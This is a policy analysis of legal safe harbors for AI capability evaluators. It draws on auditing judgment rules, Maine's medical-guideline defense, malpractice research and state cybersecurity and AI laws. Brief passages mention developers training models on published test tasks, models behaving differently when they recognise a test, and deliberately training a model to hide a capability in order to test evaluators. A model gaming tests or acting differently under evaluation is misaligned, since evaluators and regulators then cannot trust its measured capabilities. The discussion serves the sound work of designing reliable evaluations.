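The auditors in the experiment made hypothetical choices and had never worked under such a rule. They could also rely on traditional procedures, while evaluators who test each new generation of models have to improvise more. But people in both fields would need to justify a departure. A drafter could try to balance that burden by requiring written reasons for keeping an old step as well as for replacing it, though nobody seems to have tested that.

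### What jurors and clients do with the rule

*Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment of auditor legal culpability* (Brown, Majors and Peecher, 2020) reports two experiments about auditors who had failed to detect a fraud. The judgment rule made jurors less likely to blame the auditor, but the minority who still found against the auditor awarded higher damages than jurors who did so without the rule. As an invented example, if the chance of losing fell from 60% to 40% and the average award rose from $10m to $15m, the auditor's expected payment would stay at $6m. A small evaluator might still gain, because it couldn't pay either award and would lose less often.

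In an earlier experiment, *The effect of an Audit Judgment Rule*, Kang, Trotman and Trotman (2015) studied members of audit committees, the directors who question a company's auditors. The rule made them feel more accountable for the accounts, and innovative procedures made them more comfortable. On average, neither changed how many questions they asked or how probing the questions were. This is weak evidence that a developer's board would question its evaluator just as closely if the evaluator had legal protection.

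Auditors may also overestimate how much jurors dislike new methods. In a study summarised in *Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (2023), jurors thought auditors who had approved a company's internal controls were more negligent if they had relied on traditional sampling than if they had used advanced data analysis. However, Olvera, Kipp and colleagues found in *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence* (2020) that jurors judged auditors more harshly for using artificial intelligence, which fits other research on distrust of algorithms. Jurors' reactions seem to depend on the method, so an AI evaluator couldn't count on being judged more favourably for using the latest one.

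### Can reasons be invented afterwards?

Under a judgment rule, evaluators might stop testing when the money runs out and then write down a respectable reason. Dated records would make this harder, especially if evaluators had to record their plan before seeing any scores and explain each later change. But records can also be evidence against the person who keeps them. In the *Simon* case, Lybrand's files held a 1958 memorandum about the payments to Valley, and one of the defendants had read it at the time. Peecher and Zhou advise auditors to write their working papers with litigation in mind, but an evaluator who took that advice too far would leave out the doubts that make such records useful.

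The rule might also deter almost nobody, because courts would have to accept any reasonable judgment and would rarely find one they could reject. Its supporters could reply that the rule would protect only judgments, so an evaluator that never noticed a broken test set-up, and therefore made no judgment about it, would still be liable for carelessness. They could add that such lawsuits are too unlikely to deter much anyway, but that also undercuts the case for protecting evaluators from them.

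A bigger weakness of the judgment rule is that it sets no minimum amount of testing. In the first section's model, the protocol raised the effort of an evaluator at low legal risk from about two weeks to ten. Under a judgment rule, that evaluator could do two weeks' work and write a good memorandum explaining why that was enough. A combined rule would fix the total amount of testing and let the evaluator replace individual steps for good reasons recorded beforehand. This would keep the ten weeks, but the experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that many evaluators wouldn't replace steps even when allowed to.

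### Illinois borrows the auditors' standards

Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but its audit requirement begins a year later. The audit requirement covers developers that build the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that later passes the threshold has 90 days before the requirement applies.

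The auditor's main job is to check compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor must evaluate whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, assess the developer's internal controls, identify material deviations and, where appropriate, recommend improvements. The developer's duties include publishing and following a safety framework. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

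Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the standard for the audits as generally accepted auditing standards "and best practices". The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of these models, and Cooley notes that it must be free of specified conflicts of interest. In an opinion article that The Korea Times republished, James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, point out that the law has no licence, examination or disciplinary board behind these requirements, all of which exist for accountants. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California has a registry of AI auditors and that Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system.

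The Malackowskis doubt that anyone is ready to do the work. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written framework but would have to build expertise in advanced models. Evaluation laboratories have that expertise but test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis think the law forbids that arrangement, although they describe the ban as covering shared financial interests, which not every research relationship involves.

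Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An injured person therefore can't sue under the Act, but that doesn't give the auditor a defense against an ordinary claim for negligence or misrepresentation, in which a departure from auditing standards would be useful evidence for the claimant. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* quotes Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, calling the audit requirements "all liability and no standards". Detailed auditing standards do exist, but the complaint is partly right because "best practices" for advanced AI are at the vague end of Willekens and Simunic's range.

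### Auditing standards and elicitation

Accountants wrote their standards mainly for financial statements, but much of the content would suit an evaluator. Independence, planning, adequate evidence and good records matter in any test, as does the duty to do more work when something looks wrong. An auditor who applied these standards to a developer's own elicitation could check whether the tests took place, whether the staff had the budget promised in the framework, and whether the transcripts support the reported scores.

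AI evaluators can't use financial auditing standards to choose elicitation techniques or decide when to stop, because financial auditors rely on an agreed definition of a correct answer, which evaluators lack. Accounting principles specify how to record a debt, but no equivalent rules specify how much help a model should get before a tester concludes that it can't do something.

Financial auditors also have a known population to sample from. If an auditor picks 300 invoices at random from a company's records and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the invoices are wrong. If an evaluator runs the same hacking task 300 times with one test set-up and the model fails every time, he can be similarly confident that it would succeed less than 1% of the time with that set-up. The result doesn't give a limit for a different prompt or a better tool, because nobody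 has a list of all the possible prompts and tools to sample from at random.

An Illinois auditor may find in the first year that some of a developer's commitments are easier to check than others. If the developer's framework promises two weeks of elicitation on each new model, the auditor can count the days. A promise to use the best available elicitation methods is harder to check, because the auditor has to decide what those methods were and may disagree with the developer. This gives a developer that wants an easy audit a reason to promise a fixed period instead.

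## Doctors who followed clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines resemble AI testing protocols more than auditing standards do, because many specify which test to run and when a doctor can stop looking. Several American states have tried using guidelines to settle malpractice claims. These schemes protect the professional who examines the patient, so they also suit evaluators better than the rules that protect manufacturers do.

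### Maine's demonstration project

In 1990 Maine set up a five-year trial of legal protection for doctors who followed guidelines. The main aim was to reduce defensive medicine, the tests and procedures that doctors order mostly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The project covered anesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, and radiology. The original bill had also named cardiology, but the cardiologists decided not to take part.

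GAO's *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by Congress's investigative agency, describes how the state produced 20 guidelines. Each specialty had a committee. Doctors held two-thirds of the seats, and representatives of consumers, insurers, business or labor held the rest. The committees used insurers' data to find the procedures that led to claims. They took most of the guidelines from national specialty societies and wrote a few themselves. The state's medical licensing boards then held hearings and adopted the guidelines as rules, which had the force of law from January 1992.

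If a patient sued, a doctor who had joined the project could plead compliance with its guidelines as an affirmative defense. The patient couldn't use a guideline against a doctor who had departed from it, unless the doctor raised it first. The coalition behind the law wanted doctors to order fewer tests and thought they wouldn't risk doing so without protection. Letting patients use the guidelines too would have given doctors a new way to lose a lawsuit. A representative of the state's trial lawyers complained that the same injury might be compensable in New York but not in Maine.

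The defense was available in a specialty only if at least half of its doctors signed up. Far more did, from 59 of 69 radiologists to 111 of 121 emergency physicians. They joined even though a leading malpractice insurer had sent its doctors a letter describing its lawyers' doubts. One of those lawyers predicted "check-list litigation".

The committees needed doctors' support, which affected what they put in the guidelines. They avoided anything that required expensive technology, because doctors in small hospitals could not have complied. The emergency committee also considered guidelines for preventing missed diagnoses, but decided they were too complex for the first phase. Similarly, a committee of AI evaluators would probably leave out techniques that need a large computing budget if every evaluator had to be able to follow the protocol. It might also find that missed capabilities, like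 missed diagnoses, are the hardest subject to write rules about.

### Eight years without a case

By September 1993, GAO had found no example of the guidelines affecting a malpractice case. The legislature extended the project to eight years and then let it expire. No doctor used the defense in court during those eight years. Justia's *2015 Maine Revised Statutes* (2015) lists every section of the law as repealed.

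One reason was that the guidelines covered very little. The two for emergency medicine dealt with neck X-rays and transfers between hospitals, and all the guidelines together probably applied to only 1% or 2% of the state's malpractice cases. Another was that insurers and defense lawyers, not doctors, decide how to argue a case. The lawyers were wary of a defense that no court had tested. They also preferred to tell the jury that a doctor had thought hard about the patient, rather than completed a checklist. An evaluator's insurer could easily decide against using a safe harbor too.

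The project may still have had some effect outside court. Maine sends malpractice claims to a screening panel before trial, and lawyers expected the guidelines to matter most there. Two anesthesiologists told GAO that the guidelines helped them skip unnecessary tests before surgery, and another doctor said his hospital had bought the equipment it needed to comply. But GAO interviewed only eight participants, whose names came from a licensing board, so this is weak evidence of a wider change.

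A more basic difficulty in applying Maine's experience to AI is that Maine had a different goal. In the first section's model, a shield raises low effort and lowers high effort, and Maine mainly wanted to lower high effort. To illustrate why, GAO describes researchers who looked at 1,500 skull X-rays and found that restricting them to patients with certain symptoms would have avoided 435 X-rays and missed one fracture. A medical committee could reasonably accept that trade. In AI evaluation, the usual worry is that people test too little, so a shield that succeeded on Maine's terms might be a failure.

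### Oregon's old claims

Kachalia, Little and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, examined how 266 Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 would have ended if the state had had a safe harbor for doctors who followed clinical guidelines. The outcome would have changed in the doctor's favor in only 1% of the claims.

KevinMD (2014), a medical website, gives the numbers behind this result. Three claims would have turned in the doctor's favor, and 14 would have turned against the doctor for causing harm by not following a guideline. (The website gives the total as 970 claims, but three is 1% of 266.) In 41 claims, following the guidelines would have prevented the harm. *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that reviewers thought doctors could have avoided the injury in 63.1% of the claims in which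 they strayed from the guidelines. Together, the 41 claims and the 63.1% imply that doctors strayed from the guidelines in about 65 claims, or roughly a quarter of the 266.

The 14 claims turned against doctors only because patients were allowed to use the guideline too. Maine's rule barred patients from using it, so under that rule the safe harbor would have helped three doctors and hurt none. A legislature that protects AI evaluators would also have to decide whether claimants can use the testing protocol. If claimants can cite a departure from it as evidence of carelessness, even evaluators who never wanted its protection will be under pressure to follow it. Otherwise, evaluators can ignore the protocol without weakening their legal position.

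A safe harbor could have prevented at most 41 of the injuries in these claims and changed three verdicts in doctors' favor, so its possible effect on safety is much larger than its effect on liability. The figure of 41 assumes that legal protection would have made every one of those doctors follow the guideline, although the risk of being sued for poor care had not. Some may not have known about the guideline, and others may have known it but made a mistake under pressure. A safe harbor might help the first group if it led hospitals to teach the guidelines, but it would do little for the second.

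Claims are also a small and unusual sample of medical errors. GAO cites estimates from California and New York that only one in every eight to ten malpractice errors led to a claim. Missed capabilities would probably lead to claims far less often, so a similar study of evaluators would have almost no claim files to review.

### From local custom to a national standard

The best evidence on how doctors respond to a legal standard comes from a different reform. American courts traditionally judged a doctor by the practices of other doctors in the same area. Frakes explains in the web appendix to *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* that patients also had to find a local doctor willing to testify against a colleague. In the second half of the twentieth century, most states changed to a national standard.

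Because states switched at different times, researchers can compare states that switched with states that did not over the same years. Frakes (2013) estimated that after a switch, the gap between state and national rates of use for various treatments and diagnostic procedures shrank by 30–50%. Frakes and colleagues (2015) found in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* that surgery rates also moved towards the national rate, especially in rural counties.

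Doctors who practice more alike don't necessarily give better care, so Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, looked at quality. They separated the states that had started below the national average from those that had started above it. The switch raised what the law expected of doctors in the first group and arguably lowered it in the second.

An earlier draft, Frakes and Jena (2015), gives detailed results from hospital records for 1977 to 2005, a period in which about 16 states switched. The table shows the estimated change in each measure after the switch, before adjusting for other differences between states. A fall is an improvement. The draft reports logarithmic estimates as if they were percentages, which overstates the larger falls, so the table shows them converted to actual percentages.

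| Measure | States that started worse | States that started better |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −7% | +5% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −42% | −1% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −33% | +5% |
| Preventable delivery complications | −33% | +12% |

The states that started worse improved on all four measures. An unusually bad record tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so these states might have improved anyway. Frakes and Jena checked this by following the states year by year, and found that the improvement appeared only after the law changed. When they also allowed each state its own long-term trend, the estimates for deaths and childbirth injuries stayed about as large or grew, but became too uncertain to rule out chance.

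In the states that started better, three of the four measures got slightly worse. Most of these changes were too small to distinguish from zero, and the rise in deaths seems to have begun before the switch. Frakes and Jena conclude in the published paper that they found no evidence of a decline. This conclusion is weaker than showing that quality held steady, because a 12% rise in delivery complications would matter if it were real.

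They suggest that doctors learn what good care is from their own experience and from their colleagues, so a better practice can survive after the legal pressure for it weakens. Similarly, an evaluation team that has learned to read its transcripts carefully may keep doing so under a protocol that doesn't require it.

### The standard and the penalty

The switch changed where the legal standard was set, but a doctor who followed national practice could still have to persuade a jury that this had been good enough for the patient. A fixed-protocol safe harbor would remove that risk. The results therefore give some reason to think that a demanding published standard would improve weak evaluators, but they don't show whether strong ones would do only the minimum once that protected them from liability.

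Frakes and Jena also studied the caps that many states have placed on what patients can recover for pain and suffering. These caps reduce the penalty doctors face without changing the standard of care. If fear of damages were keeping doctors careful, quality should have fallen after the caps came in, but Frakes and Jena found no sign that it did. Even at the pessimistic end of their estimates, the four quality measures worsened by no more than about 7%.

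These two results suggest that doctors respond more to what the law requires of them than to how much they might have to pay. If evaluators respond the same way, publishing a protocol and letting courts treat it as evidence could provide most of its benefit without any immunity. The result on caps also mildly supports the case for immunity, since reducing doctors' liability did not make their care noticeably worse.

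But malpractice insurance covers nearly all of the damages doctors owe, and the premium usually doesn't depend on the individual doctor's record, so a cap on damages changes little for the doctor personally. A small evaluator without enough insurance could lose the whole company in one case, so it might react much more strongly to protection, both in accepting work and in deciding when to stop.

The move to a national standard also did not seem to drive doctors away. *The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access to Physician Services*, a conference abstract, reports that surgical specialists became a larger share of doctors in places that had started with relatively few, and that their share did not fall in places that had started with many. This is weak evidence against the claim that people will leave a field if the law requires more of them. But surgeons have spent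 many years training for one job, while someone who tests AI models can probably find other work quickly.

### Patients and models

Medical researchers can usually find out what a guideline misses. If a doctor sends a patient home with an undetected fracture, the patient will often come back in pain, and someone can count such cases. Nobody can count the capabilities that an elicitation protocol misses if no one ever discovers them. Researchers could get a rough estimate by training a model to hide a known capability and recording how many evaluators find it. But a capability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody knew about.

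Maine's committees also knew which procedures to address first, because insurers could show them which ones had led to claims. AI evaluators have no such history of claims, so they would have to use judgment to decide what their protocol should cover, and could easily write detailed rules for parts of the work that rarely go wrong.

Even with good data, it would be hard to write guidelines that cover the points in dispute. Defense lawyers in Maine doubted that anyone could write guidelines general enough for the whole profession to accept but specific enough to settle a particular case. An AI protocol might require 100 attempts at each hacking task, and an evaluator could easily prove in court that it had made them. But a dispute over a missed capability would more likely concern the prompts, the tools or the decision to stop, which the number of attempts would not settle. If the protocol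 covered those in general terms, for example by requiring "reasonable elicitation effort", the parties would still have to argue about what was reasonable.

Maine's anesthesia guidelines dealt with some of this by letting anesthesiologists depart from them when following them would be medically inappropriate. The anesthesiologist then had to record the circumstances and the care provided in the patient's file. This resembles the combined rule suggested for auditors in the last section. Nobody tested the defense in court, so it is unclear how a judge would have treated a doctor who relied on this exception.

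The biggest difference may be that publishing an AI testing protocol could make it less accurate, even if nobody has invented a better method. A patient's neck doesn't change when a committee publishes a guideline about neck X-rays, and bacteria that become resistant to a recommended drug are reacting to the drug, not the guideline. But a developer can read a testing protocol and train its model on the published tasks, or on refusing requests that look like them. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Keeping the exact tasks secret would help, but evaluators would then need another way to prove that they had followed the published standard.

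### How quickly guidelines age

Guidelines also go out of date. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* summarises a study in which Shekelle and colleagues reviewed 17 guidelines from an American federal agency. They estimated that at least one in ten was no longer valid after 3.6 years and about half were out of date after 5.8 years. They recommended reassessing every guideline after three years.

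Individual recommendations seem to age at a similar pace. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites evidence that about 20% are out of date within three years. It adds that 14 of 35 handbooks for guideline writers recommend a review after two or three years, but that the responsible organisations struggle to keep to this schedule.

In practice the gap can be much longer. *Updated recommendations* examined nine revised guidelines from NICE, the body that writes them for England's health service, and found a median of 7.2 years between versions. If recommendations went out of date at a steady 20% every three years, about two in five would be obsolete by the time a new version appeared. This is only a rough estimate, because the 20% rate comes from other guidelines. But a doctor with a safe harbor could follow bad advice for several years with full legal protection.

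Maine did better, at least at first. In March 1993, 14 months after its guidelines took effect, the obstetrics committee updated them to match changes in the national society's standards. Relying on a national body spared the committee from reviewing all the research itself. AI evaluators have no equivalent body with a long record of revising its advice. A legislature could instead set a deadline for adopting each revision, as some cybersecurity laws do, but somebody would still have to write the revisions.

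Medicine has also tried revising guidelines continuously. From March 2020, NICE maintained "living" guidelines on COVID-19, which its staff monitored continuously and changed when new evidence or another trigger required it. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, distinguish major changes in the evidence from minor updates that left it largely intact. An elicitation protocol could work this way if somebody paid for permanent staff. But a major change might arrive halfway through an evaluation, and the evaluator would need to know whether the version it had started with still protected it. A safe harbor could protect an evaluator that finished under the old version, provided it told the developer in its report which new steps it had not tried.

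## Companies that followed a published security or AI framework

Security standards, unlike medical guidelines, have to deal with attackers who keep inventing new methods, much as AI testers keep finding better ways to draw out what a model can do. A company that followed good security advice from three years ago may be easy to break into today. Several American states still protect companies that followed a published security framework from some consequences of a data breach, provided they adopt each new edition within a set time. Texas and Colorado later wrote related provisions into AI laws.

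### Ohio's defense

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, was the first of these laws. According to *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis from Cleveland State University, it aims to improve security by offering businesses an affirmative defense if they can show they had a qualifying program. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity program. The program must "reasonably conform" to a recognised framework.

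Most companies can choose from six frameworks or combine them. These include the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, the Center for Internet Security's critical controls, and the international ISO 27000 standards. Companies already subject to certain federal rules, such as those on health records or financial privacy, can rely on those instead. A company that follows the payment card industry's standard must also follow one of the six frameworks.

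Ohio's definition of reasonable conformity is circular. A program reasonably conforms to a framework if it "reasonably conforms to the current version", so a court would have to decide how many gaps a program can have and still conform. The act is more specific about a program's proper scale, which depends on the company's size and activities, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of security tools and the company's resources. Considering resources may suit a small shop with a customer list, but the same rule for AI evaluators would let them use a small budget as a defense.

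The defense defeats tort claims alleging that a lack of reasonable security controls led to a data breach. Tort claims are over wrongs other than breach of contract, so a customer can still sue over a broken contractual promise. If a company proves the defense, it wins against a tort claim even if a jury would have found one of its controls careless. Ohio has no separate exception for a company that knew about a weakness, although a claimant could argue that a security program that ignored it wasn't designed to protect against "anticipated threats", as the act requires.

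### What other states changed

Utah and Connecticut followed in 2021, and Texas in 2025. Their laws name many of the same frameworks but protect companies from quite different things.

| State | What a compliant company avoids | What else loses the protection | Time to adopt a new edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Tort claims over a data breach | No separate exception | One year |
| Utah | Claims over poor security, response or notification | Ignoring a known threat that caused the breach | One year |
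| Connecticut | Punitive damages | Gross negligence, or wilful or wanton conduct | Six months |
| Texas | Punitive damages, if the company has fewer than 250 employees | No separate exception | One year, or until the new edition's implementation date if later |

Utah's defenses are the broadest. Under the Utah Legislature's *Data Security Amendments* (2021), they aren't limited to tort claims, and a company can qualify by running its own reasonable security program instead of following a named framework. Such a program includes a coordinator, staff training, risk assessments and updates when circumstances change. Utah also lets the parties to a contract use the defense in other states' courts by choosing Utah law, to the extent those courts allow it. An evaluator could use a similar clause against a client, but not against someone who hadn't signed the contract.

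A company loses Utah's protection if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to apply known remedies within a reasonable time, and suffered the breach as a result. For the evaluator whose staff knew of a newer technique, this rule would probably be stricter than the warning-sign rule in the breast implant case. A court applying Utah's wording could treat the possible hidden ability as the threat and the technique as the known remedy.

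Utah does not count a risk assessment as actual notice, so companies can look for their own weaknesses without creating evidence that would defeat their defense. But a company could learn of a serious weakness from an assessment, leave it unfixed and argue that it never had notice. For evaluators, a better exclusion might cover general reviews of their methods but not evidence that a particular model's test had gone wrong.

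Connecticut and Texas protect companies only from punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Texas calls these exemplary damages. Courts usually reserve them for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021) withdraws protection for gross negligence and for wilful or wanton conduct, so there can't be many cases in which it helps. Texas has no such exception, even though gross negligence is one of the main grounds for exemplary damages there. A small Texas company with a qualifying program could therefore avoid these damages for conduct that would lose it protection in Connecticut.

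If the $10m damages in the first section's model were all compensation, a safe harbor like Connecticut's or Texas's wouldn't change any figure in the table. It would neither tempt a careful evaluator to stop early nor reassure one that feared bankruptcy.

The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) adjusts its requirements to a company's size. Companies with fewer than 20 employees need simplified measures, including password policies and training. Those with 20 to 99 employees need moderate measures, including a basic set of the Center for Internet Security's controls. Larger companies must comply with a full framework. But another clause requires every program to conform to a recognised framework, and a court would have to reconcile that clause with the lighter rules for small companies.

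### Florida's veto

In 2024, Florida's legislature passed House Bill 473, which would have gone further by freeing local governments and companies from liability for a cybersecurity incident if they had substantially complied with the relevant standards. Florida Politics' *Gov. DeSantis vetoes lawsuit protections for cybersecurity breaches, three other bills* reports that the bill passed the House 81 to 28 and the Senate 32 to 8.

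Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it on 26 June. In a letter quoted in Radey Law's *Governor DeSantis Vetoes Cybersecurity Liability Protection Bill* (2024), he objected that broad protection for substantial compliance with minimum standards "incentivizes doing the minimum when protecting consumer data" and might leave consumers without adequate recourse. He suggested that supporters work with the state's cybersecurity council on an alternative.

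The bill's sponsor, Mike Giallombardo, replied that full compliance "is nearly impossible", partly because the standards change so often (Florida Trend's *Liability Protection*). Both men had a point. A claimant can defeat a safe harbor that requires perfect compliance by finding one missed step that had nothing to do with the breach, while a safe harbor that requires only substantial compliance may protect a company that missed the step that would have stopped the attack. A drafter could avoid both results by excusing only gaps that didn't contribute to the harm. If an evaluator missed a capability, though, the parties might have to rerun the test to find out whether a gap in compliance had mattered.

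The bill also addressed whether failure to comply could be used as evidence of negligence, a question Maine had faced with its medical guidelines. According to the Florida Senate's *Cybersecurity Incident Liability* (2024), certain failures would not have been evidence of negligence. Ohio's act creates no new right to sue a company that ignores the frameworks, but it does not bar a claimant from citing them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

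### Measuring the effect

Supporters expected these laws to improve security, while DeSantis expected Florida's to weaken it. Lawsuits are a poor way to find out who was right. Counsel Stack's *Ohio Statutes* lists two 2025 decisions as related to Ohio's defense, *Giddings v. CBIZ Benefits & Insurance Services* in federal court and *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Commission* in the Ohio Court of Claims. The listing doesn't establish that either defendant proved the defense.

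The law might have worked even if no company had ever won with the defense. Companies may have improved their security and avoided a breach, or used the defense to negotiate a cheaper settlement. A defendant also has to prove facts about its program to use the defense, so a court may dismiss a weak claim on other grounds first. But frequent wins wouldn't show that the law had made anyone safer, because the winners might have followed the frameworks anyway to satisfy customers or insurers.

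Breach figures can also mislead, because a company that improves its monitoring may detect and report more breaches. If a state normally recorded 100 breaches a year, the number would typically vary by about ten from year to year by chance, which is enough to hide a 10% improvement. Researchers could compare states that passed these laws at different times, as Frakes did with medical standards, but large companies usually run one security program for the whole country.

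A more useful survey would ask companies which framework they followed before and after their state's law, how completely they followed it, and what they did beyond it. The last question matters most for DeSantis's objection, because if weak companies adopted a framework while strong ones dropped their extra precautions, the adoption rate would rise but security might get worse.

### Texas and Colorado apply the idea to AI

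Texas passed a separate AI law in 2025 that took effect in January 2026. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) prohibits, among other things, building an AI system intended to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and the company first gets 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus daily amounts if it continues.

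Under this law, following NIST's guidance protects a defendant only if it also discovers the violation through an internal review. It must have substantially complied with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI or with another recognised framework. A defendant can also escape liability without following a framework if it discovers the violation in one of several other ways, including feedback from others and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave.

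The testing route rewards a developer for finding a problem, whereas a safe harbor for evaluators would protect an evaluator who looked for the problem and missed it. A developer gets no help from the testing route if its evaluator runs every test and overlooks the violation, so it has some reason to hire an evaluator who is good at finding violations. But this incentive is odd in a law where several of the bans depend on intent, because a company would be using tests to discover what its own staff had meant to do.

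Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a court would have presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it complied with its duties under the act and the attorney general's rules. The act also gave an affirmative defense to a company that discovered and cured a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. IRMI, an insurance publisher, explains that the company also had to comply with the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, or a recognised alternative. Colorado required this compliance however the company discovered the violation, while Texas requires it for only one method of discovery.

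Colorado never put this safe harbor into effect. Legislators had delayed the act until 30 June 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no safe harbor for companies that follow NIST's framework or its international counterpart, ISO 42001 (National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026).

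The repeal is weak evidence that legislators had turned against safe harbors. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain bad outcomes and offer a human review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the law also drops the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the required risk-management program. Without a duty of reasonable care, there was no need for a presumption that a company had met it.

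### Protection in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a different condition in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would make AI developers immune from civil claims over errors their products make when professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how it trained and tested the model and how it intends the model to behave, and warn professionals about known limitations. It would have 30 days to update this information after releasing a new version or discovering a significant failure. Recklessness or wilful misconduct would end the immunity.

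Disclosure doesn't go out of date the way a list of tests does, because the developer has to describe the current product. It also lets the professional decide whether the product is good enough for the job. But the bill's update period starts when the developer discovers a failure, so a developer that doesn't look as hard for failures has fewer to disclose. A developer could also satisfy the condition by publishing a weak set of tests.

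If an evaluator listed the techniques it had left out, the developer could pay for more work, but a stranger whom the model later injured would not have had that chance. Disclosure is therefore a better reason to limit claims by clients than claims by the public.

### How long an old edition protects

A legislature that uses a published standard has to decide whether to name one edition or whichever edition is current. If the law names one edition, companies know exactly what they need to do, and legislators can read it before they vote. Naming the current edition gives the organization that writes the standard power over future lawsuits. That organization might weaken a requirement because the affected companies asked it to. Some American courts have also objected to laws that adopt a private body's future rules. This objection is weaker for an optional safe harbor than for a compulsory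 rule, and weaker still when a government agency such as NIST writes the standard.

The usual argument for naming the current edition of a framework is that a fixed edition never expires. NIST published version 1.1 of its Cybersecurity Framework on 16 April 2018 and version 2.0 on 26 February 2024. The table shows how long a company could have relied on version 1.1 under different rules.

| Rule | Last day of reliance on version 1.1 | Age of version 1.1 by then |
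|---|---|---|
| Current edition, with no time to adapt | 25 February 2024 | 5 years, 10 months |
| Current edition, with Connecticut's six months | 26 August 2024 | 6 years, 4 months |
| Current edition, with Ohio's one year | 26 February 2025 | 6 years, 10 months |
| Fixed 2018 edition | None, unless the legislature acts | No limit |

Most of the delay came before companies had a new edition to adopt. NIST took almost six years to replace the old edition, while Connecticut's shorter adoption deadline saved six months. Because AI tests change quickly, paying someone to revise the protocol would help more than arguing about whether evaluators should have six months or a year to adopt the revision.

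Ohio gives the extra year to adopt a revised framework only to a company that already conformed to the old edition. If a company uses several frameworks and two or more change, it has until one year after the latest revision to adopt all the changes. A company that used both the NIST framework and NIST's Special Publication 800-171 could have stayed with version 1.1 of the framework until 14 May 2025, because NIST revised 800-171 on 14 May 2024. On a literal reading, another revision before then could have extended the deadline again.

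Ohio gives companies one year from a new edition's publication to adopt it. The original bill would have counted the year from the edition's effective date, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. Texas's cybersecurity law can allow more time. If a standards body published a new edition on 1 March 2027 with an implementation date two years later, a Connecticut company would have to adopt it by 1 September 2027, an Ohio company by 1 March 2028 and a Texas company by 1 March 2029.

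Texas's AI law gives companies no time to catch up when a framework changes. If the law is read literally, a company that relied on an internal review could lose the defense on the day NIST published a new profile, unless its old practices still amounted to substantial compliance or it could point to another recognised framework. That is harsh, but a one-year catch-up period could be worse in AI testing, because for a year after a protocol was corrected, an evaluator could keep using the old test set-up even though it was known to produce misleadingly low scores.

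Utah has a more flexible rule for companies that rely on government regulations. They must adopt amendments within a reasonable time, which depends on the urgency of the change, the risk to people's data and the cost. An AI protocol could set a separate deadline for each change, perhaps a week for correcting broken scoring software and six months for a technique that needs new equipment.

Even a reference to the current edition can become outdated. Ohio's act refers to NIST's "framework for improving critical infrastructure cybersecurity", a title that NIST dropped when it published version 2.0. Texas still used the old title in its 2025 law. A court would almost certainly treat version 2.0 as the successor, but it would have more trouble deciding which standard applied if an AI testing body split its protocol in two or shut down.

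To qualify for protection in Utah and Texas, a company must have had its security program in place at the time of the breach. That date makes sense because the company can keep improving the program until then. But an evaluator finishes its work when it delivers the report, and the harm may come years later. The evaluator should have to meet the edition of the standard in force when it tested the model, unless it has agreed to keep testing.

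### Frameworks and test protocols

NIST's AI framework and the ISO standards are mostly management frameworks. They describe how an organisation should assign responsibility, identify its risks, choose suitable measures, check whether they work and make improvements. A test protocol, by contrast, specifies which methods to use and how to record the result. The payment card standard is closer to a protocol because it includes specific requirements, such as scanning for weaknesses at least every three months.

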